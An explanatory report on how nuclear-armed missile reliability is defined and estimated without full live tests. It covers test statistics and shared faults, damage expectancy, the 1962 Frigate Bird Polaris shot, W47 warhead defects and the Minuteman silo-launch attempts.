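# Reliability of Nuclear Forces That Cannot Be Tested Whole

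## What reliability means for a nuclear force, and why it cannot be tested whole

The reliability of a nuclear weapon is the probability that it works as intended when used under stated conditions. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they mount many of them on ballistic missiles, rockets that burn for a few minutes and then release one or more warheads to coast through space and fall on their targets. No state has fired a nuclear-armed missile in war. In peacetime, states fly the missiles without live warheads and test parts of both missiles and warheads on the ground. They have also exploded warheads without missiles, though most stopped doing so in the 1990s. Governments must therefore infer the reliability of the complete system from tests of its parts. Military officers, weapons laboratories and outside critics have argued since the early years of the missile age about how much these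 tests prove.

Definitions of reliability differ in how many of the steps between launch order and explosion they cover. *What Reliability Means to SAC* (Anderson, 1960) gives the definition used by Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. It is the probability that, once the crew has the launch order and presses the button, the missile flies and its warhead explodes with its design yield (the energy it releases) on the specified target. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, uses a narrower definition. A white paper from Sandia National Laboratories, *DOE Nuclear Weapon Reliability Definition*, gives it as the probability of achieving the specified yield at the target, throughout the warhead's life and in all the conditions it meets after leaving storage, "assuming proper inputs". Under that proviso, a missile that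 breaks up in flight does not count against the warhead's reliability. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), an American advocacy group, includes delivery in its definition and takes the usual requirement to be a yield within 10 percent of the design figure. A warhead reliability of 0.95 therefore does not imply a missile system reliability of 0.95, and a reliability percentage means little unless one knows which definition it uses.

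### One missile, from launch order to detonation

When a crew in an underground launch centre receives an order to fire, the launch can fail because the crew makes a mistake or because a console, a cable or the silo door does not work. If the missile leaves the silo, its rocket motors must ignite, burn evenly and drop off in turn. Its guidance system must bring it to the right speed and direction at the moment it releases the warhead, because a simple ballistic warhead cannot steer afterwards. The re-entry vehicle, the shell around the warhead, must survive the heat and deceleration of passing through the atmosphere. Finally, the fuze must trigger the warhead at the right moment, and the warhead must explode with its intended yield.

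Give each of these five stages (launch, boost, guidance, re-entry, detonation) a success probability of 0.95. The missile needs all of them, so the probabilities multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nearly one missile in four fails, even though no stage fails more than one time in twenty. Each of the five stages would need a reliability of about 0.98 for the missile to reach 0.9 overall. NTI's *Risky Business* gives 0.9 as a common minimum for American warheads alone.

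Multiplying the success rates of the stages is always valid if each rate is the chance of passing a stage given that the missile has passed the earlier ones. Test programmes rarely measure rates this way. They test motors on a stand and fuzes in a laboratory, and multiplying the resulting rates assumes that the stages fail independently. For a single missile, this assumption causes limited error as long as the five rates are right. Suppose each stage has a 5 percent failure rate. If no missile would fail at more than one stage, the failures add up to 25 percent and the reliability is 0.75. If all the failures occur in the same badly made 5 percent of missiles, the reliability is 0.95. The simple product is about 0.77, near the pessimistic end of that range.

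The calculation can be wrong when one stage damages the next. For example, vibration during boost might loosen a connector in a fuze that passed every bench test. The 0.95 assigned to the fuze would then be too high, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

Some factors in the American calculation do not come from success rates. The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a chapter from the early 2000s on keeping warheads sound without explosions, describes models that split each weapon into functional blocks and give each block a failure probability from tests on random samples. For the nuclear part, however, American laboratories have historically certified with 100 percent certainty that it will reach its specified yield, provided the other parts work within their tolerances. This certification, a formal expert statement that a weapon meets its requirements,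 sets the nuclear part's factor in the calculation at 1, based on past explosions, careful manufacture, inspection and judgement.

### Four kinds of test and their gaps

A component test tries one part or subsystem on its own. It is cheap, and engineers can repeat it in heat, cold and vibration. The National Academies count about 6,000 components in a typical modern American weapon, and under a ban on nuclear explosions engineers can still test all of those outside the nuclear subsystem. A component test does not check the joints between parts, such as connectors.

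A flight test launches a real missile with an unarmed, instrumented payload. For American warheads, the payload is often a stockpile weapon whose nuclear subsystem has been replaced with measuring equipment of nearly the same mass. A flight test checks how the parts work together and can follow the sequence of events almost to the end, but it cannot show whether the warhead would have produced its intended yield.

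A nuclear explosive test sets off a nuclear device, usually underground and apart from its missile, without putting it through launch, space or re-entry. The device may also differ from the deployed design. The United States conducted more than 1,000 test explosions, but only a small fraction of the warhead designs tested were identical to ones that entered the stockpile. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded one stockpile weapon a year, almost always a newly built one. The National Academies concluded that such tests never provided a statistical basis for confidence in stockpiled weapons and were never intended to.

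Only a full-scale live trial, firing the complete system as in war and exploding its nuclear warhead, tests the whole chain at once. The United States, the Soviet Union and China have all exploded warheads carried by missiles. The best-known American case is a Polaris missile that a submarine fired in 1962.

The value of each of these tests also depends on its representativeness, meaning how closely the tested item and the test conditions match the real ones. Anderson argued that when a system's makers developed it in Florida and demonstrated it in California, the results did not necessarily give SAC a true measure of a missile based in Wyoming. He wanted some tests held without notice so that crews would feel something like the pressure of war.

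### Why live trials ended

A warhead that flies to its target explodes in the air or on the ground. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground, but an underground test cannot include a missile's flight to its target, so these three states could no longer legally test a missile and its live warhead together, from launch to explosion. France and China did not sign. France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

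Safety and cost also discouraged live trials. Missiles of that period failed often, and a failed trial could drop a nuclear warhead somewhere along the route. In July 1962 an American range crew at Johnston Island in the Pacific had to blow up a malfunctioning Thor rocket on its launch pad with a warhead aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but the wreck scattered plutonium over the site. Even a successful trial spreads fallout. Each trial also uses up a missile and a warhead and needs a cleared stretch of ocean, with ships and aircraft to take measurements. A state would have to pay for dozens of trials to get reliability statistics.

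Underground explosions continued for three more decades. The United States conducted its last in September 1992, and the next month President George H. W. Bush signed a law that limited further tests and began a nine-month moratorium. President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium until 1996, when negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions everywhere. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), countries had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American.

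The treaty is still not in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in September 2026, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. North Korea is the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

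The restraint has come under strain. Washington accuses Russia and China of conducting very small tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press). The Arms Control Association notes that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis". The energy secretary soon denied any such plan, and by late September 2026 no test had followed. Any new test would almost certainly take place underground, and the 1963 treaty would still rule out testing a complete missile with a live warhead, so a return to testing would recover only one kind of partial evidence.

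### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a state could fire complete missiles and every shot worked. Let R be the true reliability and n the number of shots. If the shots are independent, the chance that all n succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A low R makes a perfect record unlikely, so the record counts as evidence against low values of R. The usual convention is to reject any value that would have produced a perfect record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

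Rⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln R.

That borderline is the confidence bound, the lowest reliability still compatible with the results at the stated confidence, here 95 percent. For R = 0.90 the formula gives 28.4, so testers need 29 successes and no failures. For 0.95 it gives 58.4, so they need 59, and for 0.99 it gives 298.1, so they need 299. The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure probability testers want to exclude.

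Sandia uses the same rule. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, states it as an upper limit on the failure probability and works at 90 percent confidence, which somewhat reduces the number of samples required.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Tests without failure, 90% confidence | Tests without failure, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 |
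| 0.99 | 230 | 299 |

Even good weapons often fail to meet this rule. A missile that is 95 percent reliable has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 shots without a failure, and one that is 99 percent reliable still fails at least once about a quarter of the time. If one shot fails, testers need 46 shots in total to support the same claim as 29 shots without a failure. Records with many failures leave even more uncertainty. In Anderson's example, five of ten missiles worked, and the true reliability could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent at 80 percent confidence. Ten successes in twenty shots gave the same range at 95 percent confidence.

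Component tests can sometimes give as much evidence of reliability as live trials. Suppose engineers test each of the five stages 29 times and see no failures. The chance of that record is the product of the five stage reliabilities, raised to the 29th power. The expression is the same for 29 successful shots of the complete missile, so the same lower bound of 0.90 applies to the reliability of the whole chain. This holds only if the stages are independent, the test conditions match the real ones, and the five tests together cover everything in the missile. Most disputes about nuclear reliability concern these three conditions. Even the arithmetic gets hard when the stages have different sample sizes and a few tests fail. Darby (2018), in *Estimating Uncertainty for Meeting Probabilistic Goals*, calls it almost impossible to combine confidence levels across many events.

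### Faults that missiles share

The zero-failure rule assumes that missiles fail independently and with the same probability. Some failures are independent, such as a bad solder joint in one missile or a cracked seal in another, but a common-cause fault is a single defect shared by many units, so that they fail together. It may come from a design error, a contaminated batch of material, or a component that ages at the same rate in every weapon.

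Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, compares independent and shared failures using 1,000 weapons that each have a 0.1 chance of failing. If the weapons fail independently, the average number of failures is 100, and the chance of 130 or more is only 0.0013. If the 0.1 is instead the chance of a single fault that disables every weapon, the average is still 100, but the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.1. Aiming a second missile at a target guards against independent failures but not against a shared fault, which would disable both missiles. Darby proposes a screening rule that assumes the worst about any shared defect inspectors notice. If a type of weapon must be 0.9 reliable, a defect calls for closer study as soon as it could affect more than a tenth of those weapons.

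Sampling may catch a shared fault more easily than a scattered one, because any sampled unit can show it. But if the fault appears only in conditions that no test reproduces, 299 clean tests provide no evidence about whether it exists.

### Chance, ignorance and the one-shot device

The outcome of a launch can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance variation, which no amount of study removes. Even someone who knew that reliability was 0.9 could not tell whether the next missile would work. The second is lack of knowledge. Nobody knows whether the figure is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.97, but more or better evidence would narrow it down.

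An average does not show this second kind of uncertainty. Darby compares ten tests without a failure with a million tests without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero in both cases, but at 90 percent confidence the failure probability could be as high as 0.20 after ten tests and only about two in a million after a million tests. He adds that the people who set numerical goals for nuclear weapons do not say how much uncertainty about meeting them is acceptable.

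Risk analysts separate the two using a method they call "probability of frequency". They assume that weapons fail at some definite frequency and assign probabilities to the values it might have. An appendix to a National Academies review applies the idea to QMU, the American method of comparing a warhead's distance from failure with the uncertainty about that distance. When tests are few, it is hard to know what to base these probabilities on. Engineers who have good grounds for a starting estimate can update it as results arrive. Without such grounds, Darby warns, a biased starting estimate dominates the answer, so he prefers to state only a lower and an upper bound.

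A missile is a one-shot device. Using it destroys it, so the missile tested is never the one relied on. Bierbaum and Wright (2002), in *Reliability assessment methodology for 1-shot systems*, also count fire-suppression equipment and the fail-safe systems of nuclear power plants as one-shot devices. Uncertainty from both chance and ignorance is harder to measure for such devices.

No missile can be fired twice, so test firings cannot distinguish a force in which every missile has a 10 percent chance of failing from one in which a tenth of the missiles are certain to fail and the rest are certain to work. The remedies are quite different, because in the second force inspectors could find the defective missiles.

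Faults also stay hidden. A faulty lorry breaks down on the road and its owner repairs it. Bierbaum, in *A Conceptual Model for "Inherent Reliability" for Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a warhead with a factory defect sits in storage until someone samples it, and that finding a defect present in 1 percent of weapons takes 100 tests on average. She separates a stockpile's inherent reliability, which nobody ever knows, from its estimated reliability, which changes as evidence comes in. The estimate can stay the same for years while the weapons get worse. Engineers have sometimes found very large factory defects late in a weapon's life. In some cases the test programme could not detect the defect, or rarely tested the narrow conditions that exposed it. In others the defect affected only part of the stockpile or had come in with a later upgrade.

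Destructive testing also uses up weapons from the stockpile it is meant to assess. In Darby's example, inspectors draw 37 weapons from a population of 100 and find no defects. They can then claim with 90 percent confidence that no more than five of the original 100 were bad. If the tests destroyed the 37, all five possible duds are among the 63 that remain, and the reliability inspectors can claim drops from 95 percent to about 92. The problem is worst for small arsenals. With only ten weapons, inspectors would have to draw nine to show 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence.

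Counting failures cannot give the probability of a fault that the whole force shares. The fault is either present or absent, and a force would probably face a general war only once. "A 10 percent chance that every missile fails" therefore expresses the speaker's uncertainty, and no series of trials could confirm it as a frequency.

### Damage expectancy

War planners need a number all the same. The one they use is damage expectancy, the probability that a weapon assigned to a target will do the intended damage once everything along the way has had its chance to go wrong. St. Ledger (2017), in *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists*, gives the usual formula:

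damage expectancy = launch survival × arrival × weapon system reliability × damage

Damage expectancy is the product of four factors. Launch survival is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy attack and can still launch, and arrival is the chance that it gets past the defences. Weapon system reliability is the carrier's reliability, supplied by US Strategic Command, times the warhead's, supplied by the Department of Energy. The last factor is the chance that a properly working weapon does damage of a stated severity. If the factors are 0.9, 1.0, 0.85 and 0.95, the damage expectancy is about 0.73.

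The number of weapons a planner assigns to a target depends on their reliability. St. Ledger considers a missile silo that planners want to destroy with a probability of 0.90, using weapons with a reliability of 0.85 and a damage probability of 0.95. One weapon gives a probability of 0.81. Two that arrive almost together give 0.93, because the first destroys the second if it explodes, so the second helps only if the first fails. The 0.93 assumes that the two weapons fail independently. If a single shared fault accounts for the 0.15 probability of failure, two or even ten weapons still give only 0.81.

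A force also needs more missiles when its reliability is uncertain. Anderson wanted a 95 percent chance of destroying each target, assuming one delivered warhead was enough. This takes two missiles per target if reliability is known to be 0.80, and six if it is known to be 0.40. He then supposed that each figure came from only 20 test firings and planned on the lower bounds at 90 percent confidence, 0.65 and 0.25. The requirement rose to three and ten missiles, respectively. His numbers were illustrative, but they show why he said that confidence "can be more vital than basic reliability".

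The factors in the product were also negotiated. In 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower created a joint staff at SAC's headquarters to coordinate Air Force and Navy targeting, and it adopted SAC's damage expectancy method at once. The Naval Submarine League's *The Battle for Polaris Survival* recalls that the staff agreed on 75 percent for the launch and flight of the Navy's new Polaris missile and 1.0 for the submarine's survival. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, doubted the 1.0, and in 1961 he ordered a war game to test it. Umpires rolled dice for six weeks to play out a few hours of action, and 36 of 48 missiles reached their targets, exactly 75 percent. Power replied that the game had shown the results of one set of circumstances and proved nothing conclusive about Polaris. The staff kept the 1.0 in its calculations for more than 25 years.

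## The 1962 Polaris shot and the warhead faults found afterwards

In May 1962 the Navy fired a Polaris missile with a live nuclear warhead over the Pacific. The test, code-named Frigate Bird, is the only time the United States has launched a strategic missile (one built to reach targets in an enemy's homeland) and let its nuclear warhead explode at the end of the flight. Both the missile and the warhead worked. But by 1966, according to a figure repeated in popular accounts, three-quarters of the warheads of one version of that design would have failed to explode.

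### A missile on patrol before its first complete trial

Polaris went to sea before anyone had tested the whole weapon. The first submarine left on patrol in November 1960. *Operation Dominic I*, the Defense Nuclear Agency's official history of the 1962 Pacific tests, reports that all five boats of the first class had been on patrol by the end of 1961. The Navy had launched unarmed missiles from under water off Cape Canaveral and had tested the subsystems separately and in various combinations, but it had never exploded the Polaris nuclear device in the form the missile carried.

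Some of the most prominent doubters were bomber generals. Power had contested the Navy's planning figures, and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, preferred bombers to missiles. Both had a stake, since Polaris competed with Air Force weapons for money. Their doubts still had a technical basis, because the United States had never exploded a warhead that had been through re-entry.

The chance for the Polaris shot came when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, ending a moratorium in place since 1958. The United States responded with its own test series in the Pacific, Operation Dominic, which included the shot. The main aim was to prove that the system worked when a regular crew fired it in conditions like those of war, and the secondary aim was to prove the warhead.

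### The shot of 6 May 1962

The Navy chose its newest missile submarine, USS Ethan Allen, which had entered service the previous August. The boat had made five successful test launches and was about to leave on its first patrol. Before it sailed for the Pacific, technicians fitted four of its missiles with tracking beacons and a system that let range officers destroy a missile in flight. The launch was due on 5 May, but communications problems and bad weather delayed it by a day.

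At 14:17 on 6 May the submerged Ethan Allen fired from about 1,500 nautical miles (2,800 kilometres) east-northeast of Christmas Island. The warhead flew about 1,020 nautical miles (1,890 kilometres) towards the island. About 13 minutes after launch it exploded at 11,000 feet with a yield of about 600 kilotons, some 500 nautical miles short of land. Two American submarines watched through their periscopes from about 25 miles away.

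The warhead came down close to the aim point. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, puts the miss at less than 2 kilometres. *Operation Frigate Bird*, from the British nuclear test veterans' association BNTVA, gives an American airman's memory of a warhead arriving within two miles. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *SSBN-608 Ethan Allen-Class FBM Submarines* describes the shot as "right in the pickle barrel", an old bombardiers' phrase for a hit. A 2-kilometre miss with a 600-kiloton warhead would hardly have mattered against a city, the target Polaris was built for, but it would have mattered a good deal against a hardened silo. A single impact also cannot show how much of the miss came from an aiming error that every missile would share and how much from the scatter of one missile.

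Officials treated the result as proof that the missile system worked. The Defense Nuclear Agency's history calls the shot "the capstone on the proof of the Polaris missile system", because no other trial had run from launch to detonation.

Critics pointed out that technicians had modified the test warhead beforehand, so it did not necessarily represent the warheads on patrol. The conditions also resembled war only loosely. The missile carried test equipment, and Levering Smith, a leading engineer of the Polaris programme, was aboard the submarine. The crew was a regular one, as the plan required, but it had days to prepare, whereas Anderson had wanted some trials without notice.

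Accounts disagree about which missile the submarine fired. FAS and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic*, a page on a privately run reference site, give the A-1, the original Polaris. The blog Naval Gazing gives the longer-range A-2. This is plausible because the A-2 became operational on the Ethan Allen in mid-1962, but the blog also wrongly dates the shot to 26 May and places the target on Christmas Island. The official history does not name the model, and the distance of 1,020 nautical miles was within the range of either missile, so the question remains open. It has little bearing on reliability, which depends much more on the condition and version of the warhead.

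### Live missiles in the Soviet Union and China

Frigate Bird was the only American end-to-end test of a strategic nuclear missile. Popular accounts often wrongly treat it as the only such test by any country. WordDisk's *Operation Dominic Frigate Bird nuclear explosion*, which reproduces one of these accounts, describes it as the only one "ever carried out by either side during the Cold War".

The Soviet Union had already fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead on 2 February 1956, when it launched a medium-range R-5M from the Kapustin Yar range near the Volga. The missile flew about 1,200 kilometres to the desert near the Aral Sea, where its warhead exploded with a yield well under a kiloton. Soviet forces fired several more live missiles in 1961 and 1962. One of them, launched from a submarine in October 1961, exploded over the Arctic test range at Novaya Zemlya more than six months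 before the Ethan Allen's launch.

China conducted a similar test on 27 October 1966. It fired a DF-2A missile roughly 900 kilometres over its own territory, from its north-western launch site to the Lop Nur test ground, where the warhead exploded with a yield of about 12 kilotons.

The Defense Nuclear Agency describes Frigate Bird more carefully than the popular version does, but is still too broad in one place. It correctly calls the shot the first operational test of a strategic nuclear missile by the "U.S. or Free World". It also lists the shot, without that limit, as the first explosion of a warhead after ballistic re-entry, although the Soviet warhead of 1956 has the better claim to that.

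### What one success proves

The zero-failure rule gives a very weak result for a single shot. With n = 1 the equation becomes

R¹ = 0.05, so R = 0.05.

At 95 percent confidence, the single successful shot puts a lower bound of only 5 percent on the missile's reliability, because a missile that worked one time in twenty would still have had a 5 percent chance of passing the test. At 90 percent confidence, the lower bound rises to 10 percent.

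The Ethan Allen's five earlier launches add evidence about launch and flight only. If they count alongside the live shot, and no failures were left out, the submarine succeeded at those stages in six of six attempts, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 to the power of one-sixth, or about 0.61. The bound for the complete weapon stays at 0.05 no matter how many unarmed flights are added, because the same record would fit a missile that always flies and a warhead that explodes one time in twenty.

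Each type of warhead also had few nuclear tests. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), written at Livermore, the Californian laboratory that designed the Polaris warhead, put the usual number at fewer than ten over a weapon type's whole life. Even ten identical tests without a failure would support a lower bound on reliability of only 0.74.

A single success can still reasonably change an estimate of reliability. Suppose a sceptic thinks it equally likely that Polaris is 90 percent reliable or 30 percent reliable. A success is three times as probable in the first case as in the second, so after the shot the sceptic should favour the higher figure by three to one. The estimated chance that the next launch will succeed then rises from 0.60 to 0.75. This is a real gain from one missile, although most of the final figure comes from the two values the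 sceptic started with.

The shot was far stronger evidence against defects that were present in every missile and sure to stop it under the conditions of the test. If every Polaris warhead had broken during re-entry, or every fuze had been incompatible with the device it was meant to set off, this missile would have failed too. Its success therefore ruled out such defects. Before May 1962 no American could exclude them, because nobody had made the parts work together in sequence.

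A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the joint targeting staff already assumed that a quarter of Polaris missiles would fail in launch or flight. By that estimate, the Navy ran a one-in-four risk of a public failure before the warhead could detonate, and such a failure would have been consistent with what the planners expected.

### Three faults in the Polaris warhead

The warhead was the W47, which Livermore designed in the late 1950s. It weighed a little over 700 pounds, less than half as much as most warheads of its day. Its designers did not have time to solve a safety problem. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive at a single point produces no significant nuclear yield. According to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 3*, a test of the W47 shortly before the 1958 moratorium gave a yield of 100 tons.

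Livermore could not test a safer design under the moratorium, so it added a mechanical safety device that had to complete a movement when the warhead was armed. Other weapons had used such devices successfully. Miller and colleagues write that the designers had "every confidence that the weapon would meet its intended mission".

Corrosion later damaged this mechanism. Inspectors sampled warheads from the stockpile and found many in which the mechanism did not finish its arming movement. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. Engineers found no practical repair, so Livermore replaced the primary, the part of a thermonuclear weapon that starts the explosion, with one that was one-point safe without a mechanical device. It certified the new version with a nuclear test.

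The warhead had two other faults. Maintenance crews found corrosion of the nuclear material itself. Livermore exploded a unit that simulated the damage, used the result to decide how much corrosion was tolerable, and removed the warheads that exceeded the limit. An underground test of radiation effects showed that a material in the primary was vulnerable to conditions the warhead might meet if an enemy used nuclear-armed interceptors against it. Livermore changed the design and tested it again.

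People who disagreed about nuclear testing drew different lessons from this history. Miller and colleagues presented the W47 as a weapon that experts had judged reliable when it entered service. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, another Livermore paper from the same debate, held that it had not been adequately tested before then. Both sides accepted that the safety device had failed.

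### Where the figure of 75 percent comes from

The best-known figure for these faults traces back to a table of American warheads on the Nuclear Weapon Archive site. The W47 entry lists two versions, the 600-kiloton Y1 and the 1.2-megaton Y2. According to the entry, 75 percent of the stockpiled Y2s were inoperable in 1966, and the correction took until October 1967. The page lists Chuck Hansen's histories of American nuclear weapons among its general sources but does not cite any of them for this figure. A looser estimate, that 50 to 75 percent of the warheads would have failed, also circulates.

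The same entry contains at least one mistake, crediting the W47 to Los Alamos instead of Livermore, although a note further down the table correctly describes it as a Californian design. This is a reason to be cautious about any unsourced percentage in that row.

The official account supports the 75 percent figure only in general terms, since "a large fraction" could mean 75 percent or 40. Miller and colleagues were arguing that the country needed nuclear tests, so a dramatic figure would have helped their case, but their report was unclassified and they may not have been free to publish one. It is safe to say that a serious fault affected many W47s and became more common with age. The 75 percent figure is plausible but unconfirmed, and it applies to the Y2 in one year.

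It probably does not apply to the version that exploded in 1962. The Archive's page on Operation Dominic lists the Frigate Bird device at 717 pounds and 600 kilotons, which matches the Y1 in its table of warheads.

If the figure is right, the planners' calculations would have been badly wrong. Multiplying their 0.75 for launch and flight by 0.25 for the warhead gives each missile about a 0.19 chance of success. Two missiles aimed at one target would have had only a 34 percent chance of delivering at least one working warhead.

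### Why the shot could not have shown the fault

The W47 warhead that the Ethan Allen fired in May 1962 was less than two years old, since production had begun in June 1960. Naval Gazing notes that it worked despite having the troublesome safety device. This is consistent with the later discovery, because a mechanism that corrodes slowly can move freely in its second year and jam in its fifth. A trial in the second year does not show how fast the mechanism corrodes.

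The fault also spread unevenly. At any given time it had disabled some warheads while others still worked, so the chance that one randomly chosen warhead would reveal it equaled the share that had already failed. The table gives that chance for several shares, and the number of warheads inspectors would have to sample for at least a 95 percent chance of finding a failed one.

| Share of warheads with the fault | Chance that one shot exposes it | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
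| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 25% | 25% | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 75% | 3 |

Frigate Bird would almost certainly not have revealed the problem if only a few percent of the warheads were already bad in 1962. If 75 percent of the Y2s were bad in 1966, checking three at random would have been enough to reveal it. Inspectors could see on the ground that the arming movement stopped short, so no explosion was needed. For this fault, an ordinary component test in 1966 was more useful than a full-scale live trial in 1962.

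Repeating the live trial every year would have caught the fault eventually, but the 1963 treaty ruled that out, and each shot would have tested only one warhead. The trials also would not have revealed the weakness to enemy interceptors, because no interceptors would have been fired at the missile.

Five days after Frigate Bird, the destroyer USS Agerholm carried out another complete trial, of a much smaller weapon called ASROC, a rocket with a nuclear depth charge. The ship fired it towards a raft about 4,000 yards away, and the charge exploded under water about 40 seconds later. Its warhead, the W44, also needed more nuclear tests afterwards because of problems with one-point safety and ageing.

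## Minuteman: missiles never fired from their own silos

The Ethan Allen could sail to the test area and fire from its own launch tube, but the silos of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile since the 1960s, are fixed in farming country on the Great Plains, hundreds of miles from any ocean. The Air Force has never flown a fully fuelled Minuteman from a silo where it stood on alert.

In 1960 Anderson warned that results from Florida and California might not hold for a missile in Wyoming. He added that SAC wanted to launch from operational sites but did not have permission. SAC had to base its missile forecasts on flights from two coastal ranges and on exercises in which crews at the bases practised without firing. Anderson conceded that planners would have to adjust such data "somewhat", but nobody could measure how large the adjustment should be without a launch from a base.

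### From the silo to Vandenberg

The current version, Minuteman III, entered service in 1970. The Air Force keeps about 400 of them on alert in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Test Launch of Minuteman III ICBM* (2025) describes how one of them becomes a test missile. For a launch in May 2025, the Air Force picked a missile at random from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In such tests, technicians take the missile out of its silo partly dismantled, truck it to Vandenberg on the Californian coast and reassemble it there. It then flies unarmed for about half an hour, covering about 4,200 miles to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, where radars and other sensors track the re-entry vehicle's descent.

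Random selection stops anyone from choosing the best-kept missile and lets the Air Force apply the result to the whole force, at least for the missile itself. The silo, however, stays in Montana, along with its door, cables, power supply and the electronics that connect it to the launch crew. Vandenberg has four test silos with their own maintenance history.

The journey can also change the missile. A technician who takes it apart may tighten a connector that would have failed in Montana, or damage one that would have worked. The flight test could therefore make the missile look more or less reliable than it was in its silo.

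Test launches also allow more time for preparation. Air Force Global Strike Command's *ICBM test launch verifies multiple re-entry vehicle, system reliability* mentions months of preparation before a flight in March 2026, while a wartime crew might have minutes. The weather at Vandenberg is also milder than at the operational silos. Strategic Air Command (SAC) was concerned enough about this to run "Cold/Heat Soak" launches at Vandenberg in 1967 and 1968, which its *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988* describes as a study of long exposure to extreme conditions.

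In war, crews might fire hundreds of missiles within minutes, perhaps under attack. The largest Minuteman test launches in the SAC chronology involved two missiles, the first of them in February 1966. The test route also crosses the Pacific, while the wartime routes to the Soviet Union ran north, and this difference led to a separate dispute about accuracy.

### Seven seconds over South Dakota

The Air Force first fired a Minuteman from a silo in September 1959, during development. Air Force Test Center's *September 15, 1959* describes a tethered, full-scale missile with dummy upper stages and enough fuel for a few seconds. The launch showed that a solid-fuelled missile could leave a silo, but it took place at a rocket test station.

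In November 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved Project Long Life, which called for three short launches from operational silos at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The missiles were modified Minuteman Is, untethered and with inert upper stages. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *First Minuteman I launch*, they carried enough fuel to burn for seven seconds and travel about two miles.

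On 1 March 1965 a crew launched the first of three missiles planned for the Ellsworth tests from a silo near Newell, and it worked. The flight tested almost exactly the steps that a Vandenberg launch leaves out: a crew at its own base, using its own cables and silo door, ignited a missile and got it out of the ground. It tested little else, and as with the Polaris shot, one success gave a lower bound of only 5 percent on the reliability of even those steps. The other two launches never took place.

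### The failures at Grand Forks

SAC next tried the newer Minuteman II, which it was installing in 150 silos around Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The most detailed account is *Project Long Life II* (2012), from the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site, a museum in the former missile field. The Air Force set the launch for 12 October 1966 but postponed it after finding a malfunction in the missile's special test equipment.

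On 19 October about 150 people gathered to watch. The Air Force had evacuated five farm families. Then an electronic part that isolated the test missile from nearby armed missiles failed. A helicopter brought a replacement, but the commanders decided a hurried repair was too risky. They told the crowd they could have launched in wartime.

Nine days later the crowd returned, along with protesters led by a Catholic priest. Two crews turned their keys at the same time, but the first stage did not ignite. The Air Force confirmed that the crews had followed their procedures.

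A third attempt, renamed Giant Boost, also failed. The SAC chronology dates the failure to 14 August 1968. The museum's account implies August 1967, but the chronology is more likely to be right because it lists events day by day. After the failure, the Air Force rushed a missile with seven seconds of fuel to Vandenberg, where it flew successfully.

SAC's count is therefore one success in four attempts from operational silos. If the four were fair trials of the same thing, they would be strong evidence of a reliability problem. A system that worked 90 percent of the time would succeed at most once in four attempts less than 1 time in 250, and the record would rule out any reliability above about 0.75 at 95 percent confidence.

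Air Force Secretary Harold Brown, however, assured a North Dakota senator in February 1967, after the first two failures, that the facts of the attempts did "not reduce our confidence in Minuteman II reliability". He had a good case for the 19 October failure, because the part that failed was there only to make a peacetime launch safe. The 28 October failure is harder to set aside, because a wartime launch also needs ignition. The modifications could still have caused it, but the museum's account does not give a cause. The Air Force was judging failures of its own missile, and the record is one success in four, one in three or no evidence at all, depending on how each failure is classified.

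Brown believed that the later success at Vandenberg must have restored public confidence. It showed that a missile with the short fuel load could fly. But Anderson worried that a system might work in California and fail at its base, and the public had just seen that happen. One failure and one success are too few to tell whether the site or bad luck caused the failure.

### The plan to fly from Montana

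The Air Force then planned full-range flights from operational silos under the name Giant Patriot. The missiles were to fly from Malmstrom to a target area near the Phoenix Islands in the central Pacific, crossing Idaho and other western states. Engineers built a destruct system that fitted inside the missile so that it could be destroyed if it strayed, and in June 1972 they flew the system successfully on a Minuteman II from Vandenberg. Congress refused to pay for the Giant Patriot flights, and the Air Force never made them.

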